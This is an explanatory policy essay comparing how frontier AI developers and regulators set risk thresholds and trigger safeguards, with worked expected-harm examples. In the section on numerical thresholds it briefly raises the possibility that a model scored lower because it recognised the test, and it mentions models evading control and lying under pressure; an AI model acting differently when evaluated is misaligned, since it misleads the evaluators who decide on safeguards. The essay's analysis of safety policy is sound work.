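In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an outcome-based threshold starts from a threat scenario instead of an ability. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes this approach. It lists catastrophic outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes mass casualties, and describes scenarios that could lead to each one. Meta rates a model high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios.

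This version dates from April 8, 2026, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, which METR quotes, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The new threshold should be triggered sooner, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack even if a rival's model would also have made it possible. But the consequences are less strict. Meta used to promise to stop developing a critical-risk model that it couldn't make safe, and now promises to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

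Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change less over time than the abilities of any particular model. Because it can't wait for a catastrophe, in practice it uses tests as triggers. For cyberattacks, it begins with simple capture-the-flag exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category needs no further testing. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and withholds release until it has run harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model takes over a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.

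Like RepliBench, Meta counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 13% of attempts could score 75%. Such generous scoring suits a first screening, where missing a dangerous model is worse than running an unnecessary test.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used benchmark scores instead. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

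Outsiders could easily check these limits, but the limits concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A much more capable model would pass if it refused as often as its predecessor. A refusal test can check a safeguard, but it can't show when a model needs a stronger one. Even at an answer rate of 1 in 20, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would get at least one answer 64% of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version with the same honesty limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

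A draft xAI framework from February 2025 also proposed limits on test scores, including a placeholder limit of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test (xAI, 2025). Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and the best models then scored 35.4%, so a leading model could have stayed within that limit only by refusing questions or getting them wrong. The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 relies on an overall judgement of the evidence, and its rules for accepting risk contain no numerical limits (xAI, 2026).

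Google DeepMind's critical capability levels combine an ability with its consequences. In version 3.0 (September 2025), a model reaches the biology level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 2.0 had also used alert thresholds to flag models for closer assessment. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind dates to April 17, 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some fields. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels require assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level.

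Anthropic names its thresholds but not the tests for whether a model has reached them. In the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify the tests in advance. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument for safety, but concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

### Help compared with what?

Thresholds based on uplift also need a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones.

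| Company and version | Baseline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (biology) | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (biology) | No generative AI |
| Meta, April 2026 (all outcomes) | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline counts the gains from earlier models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the risk-management group SaferAI assessed twelve companies and found that several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which it warns could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the best existing model does, and companies add safeguards only when that figure reaches 1.5. No model would trigger safeguards, but after five models novices would be 3.7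 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

The rationale for comparing a model with its rivals is that restricting it may protect nobody if anyone can download an equally capable one. But the comparison makes one company's trigger depend on how careless other companies have been.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though signatories may add other criteria, such as risk estimates or a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

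Because a developer must have a tier that its models have not yet reached, it has to define the next tier before it needs one. OpenAI's Astra met the company's highest threshold for cyberattack in September 2026. A signatory in that position would have to define a further tier, even if it had expected the old one to remain unreached for years.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds, which may have several tiers, that they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its outcome: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

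A developer can therefore satisfy either the Code or SB 53 with triggers based on component skills, outcome measures or a mixture. Neither sets a score at which every company must act. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. It is easier to tell when a company has broken a promise to act at 50% on a named test than a promise to act "as appropriate". SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Dropping its numerical limits made xAI's commitments harder to enforce, though nothing shows that xAI dropped them because of the law.

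### Biological safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time let a model stay on ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and Anthropic could no longer argue this for biological weapons. The new safeguards included filters for dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

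Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Writing a good plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon, and the trial was too small to give a precise estimate, but doubt was enough to trigger this rule.

OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the company treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Active Site's laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices from models of that generation, but the trial was too small to show that either decision had been a false alarm.

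In April 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the lower of its two biology thresholds, which covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher threshold, for novel weapons, also referred to "significant" help at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met the higher threshold if it was read literally, but argued that a literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind.

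Anthropic revised the higher threshold on May 26. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. This wording is clearer than "significant help" and more closely tied to the danger. It is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it just after conceding that models met the old wording.

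Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protective measures for both risks anyway. This was cautious, but no commitment required the company to cover both, so it could have made the same finding and done less.

It is also easier to get evidence that a model falls short of the threshold than evidence that it has reached it. A company needs evidence from something close to a complete weapons project, which it could not ethically run, to conclude that a model can replace a leading weapons specialist. It can conclude that the model falls short by pointing to one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. Honest evaluators will therefore tend to find that a model has not reached the threshold.

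Even a numerical threshold doesn't remove this problem when the data are thin. In Anthropic's expert trials, which scored laboratory protocols, the uplift was 1.82-fold with Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, below the threshold of 2-fold that the company had set in advance. If the margin of error were only 10%, the true figure for Opus 4.5 could have been from about 1.8 to 2.2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest this could be due to chance or to the model recognising the test.

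### One signal to build, another to require

A policy can use one signal to start work on a safeguard and a later one to require it. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build. If an early skill test reaches its threshold a year before the danger becomes real, and a more realistic outcome test does so only three months before, work must start after the skill test for the safeguard to be ready in time.

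If the company starts building the safeguard at the later signal, it finishes six months too late. If the policy makes the safeguard compulsory at the earlier signal, the company has to withhold its model for nine months while it builds the safeguard. With both signals, the company can start building at the earlier one and finish just as the later one makes the safeguard compulsory, so it can keep selling the model without leaving the public unprotected.

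If progress were twice as fast, the safeguard would be three months late unless the company started work on it at a lower score, which would cause more false alarms.

Several frameworks already have stages. Google DeepMind's tracked levels come before its critical ones, and Meta's provisional rating blocks a release while further tests run. OpenAI's High threshold requires safeguards before release, while Critical requires them during development too. For automated research, Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

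One proposal for biology is to keep Anthropic's two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish tasks in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to which results would require it to escalate. For example, if novices with a model finished a difficult protocol in half the usual time, the company might have to widen its filters before release, even if nobody knew whether those novices could complete a weapon.

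Warning levels would partly correct the lopsided evidence, because a company would have to justify not acting on a worrying partial result. They would also let outsiders see why a company acted before a model reached a red line. But somebody would still have to choose the levels, and progress on one bottleneck may matter little if another remains.

False alarms are a serious objection. Suppose a policy has five independent warning signs, each of which fires for 10% of harmless models. At least one would fire for 41% of harmless models. If the policy required at least two signs to fire, the false alarm rate would fall to about 8%, but the policy would miss more dangerous models.

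Acting on a false alarm costs the developer money and can cause other problems. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and delaying a model can keep security staff from using it to find and fix flaws. A safeguard built too early may be the wrong one. These are good reasons to keep the response to an early sign cheap and reversible, such as more testing or preliminary engineering work.

### From a test score to expected harm

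A rough signal can justify a minor precaution, but a burdensome precaution needs a signal more clearly linked to the harm it is meant to prevent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. For day-to-day decisions, it recommends relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

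Nuclear regulators use explicit limits of this kind. In Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is tolerable, but it also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate.

For a danger that involves repeated attempts, such as fraud, the basic calculation is:

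expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt 400 large frauds a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The expected harm is 4 × $50 million, or $200 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, 12 frauds succeed and the expected harm rises to $600 million, an increase of $400 million a year. No single measure can provide the number of attempts, the success rates with and without the model, and the loss per success.

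| Input | Skill test | Uplift study | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 attempts | No information | No information | Past attempts, though some go unreported |
| 1% success without the model | No information | The control group's rate in a simulation | The past success rate |
| 3% success with the model | Whether the model can do the necessary steps | The assisted group's rate in a simulation | The real rate, but only after criminals have used the model |
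| $50 million per success | No information | No information | Past losses |

Rare successes would make an effect hard to detect in the uplift study, as in the laboratory trial in biology. The study would need more than 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3%, so researchers would probably test easier frauds and ask experts what the results imply for harder ones.

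SaferAI's method makes that link through Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own. A computer then draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

In the fraud example, suppose the experts expect criminals to succeed 1.5% of the time with a model that scores 40% on a test of impersonation, and 3% of the time with one that scores 70%. If a regulator would accept $200 million of extra harm a year, the success rate could rise to 2%. On a straight line between the experts' estimates, a model reaches that rate at a score of 50%, so 50% becomes the trigger. If the experts were wrong and criminals would really succeed 6% of the time with the second model, doubling its expected harm, the trigger should have been about 43%, only seven points lower.

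An error in the number of attempts could matter more. If the model made fraud so cheap that attempts doubled to 800, the expected harm would be $1.2 billion a year, and neither the skill test nor the uplift study would reveal the change. The harm also depends on how the company releases the model. If access controls kept 90% of the criminals from using it, and attempts stayed at 400, the added harm would fall from $400 million to $40 million.

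Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime model applies the same formula to several kinds of attack. It starts from about $500 billion of global harm a year without AI (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). Unrestricted public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase that harm by an estimated $67.9 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access.

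These figures are less precise than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs to illustrate the method, and they count no benefit from defenders using the same model. They also compare a yearly total, made up mostly of small crimes, with SB 53's figure for a single incident. Still, the conclusion about public access holds even if the baseline is far off. If the baseline were only the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024, the same calculation would still give about $2.3 billion in added losses.

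In biology, the calculation can at best organise experts' opinions, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the typical harm. The method still shows which skill tests matter most. If attackers already succeed at planning 90% of the time, even a model that plans perfectly raises their overall chance of success by only 11%. Doubling a 5% success rate at the hardest practical stage would double that overall chance. Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a biology trigger on uplift at the stages where attackers most often fail, but nobody has yet produced the estimates that trigger would require.

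An expected-harm model can also help decide when to start building a safeguard. In the fraud example, a safeguard that arrived six months late would cost the public $200 million. If a $20 million safeguard would prevent all of that added harm, starting early would be worthwhile as long as the warning had more than a 10% chance of being right. But the developer would pay the $20 million while other people would suffer most of the losses, so a company weighing only its own costs would wait for much stronger evidence.

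### Common thresholds across companies

The strictest company can lose customers to a rival that waits for stronger evidence. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and cites it as the reason it won't follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. A common minimum standard would reduce the advantage of waiting and let outsiders apply one test to every company instead of interpreting each company's framework.

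Companies could also improve their frameworks by adopting practices that other companies already use. SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Anterola and colleagues cite two models from April 2026 to support common thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached its High level for cyberattack, which required safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least as capable but triggered nothing, because Anthropic had dropped cyberattack from its thresholds that February. However, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview publicly, which makes the example less clear, since it acted more cautiously than OpenAI without having promised to.

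The lowest common trigger proposed for cyberattack is an outcome, the first complete takeover of the simulated network in The Last Ones within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The trigger would apply only when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This condition is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but a single success meets it. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs and an 87% chance in forty. The threshold therefore needs to specify the number of runs, or companies could reduce their chance of reaching it by testing less.

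A common test would also become outdated. The Last Ones became too easy for models within months, so a regulator that takes a year to approve a replacement would often be enforcing a test that no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Agreeing on a common threshold can also set a weak minimum. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that the three leading companies' wording already implies, and arrive at progress at five times the earlier rate for three months. That adds one extra year of progress, as does Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress over a year. But a company progressing at four times its earlier rate for a year would gain three extra years without reaching the common threshold. Anthropic could keep its stricter threshold, but might find it harder to justify once everyone else had agreed on the weaker one.

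Common triggers may therefore be most useful for light duties such as reporting, further testing or letting an outside evaluator in, which a regulator could attach to several tests at once. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. Existing law requires less than this. In California, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a threshold that all companies share.
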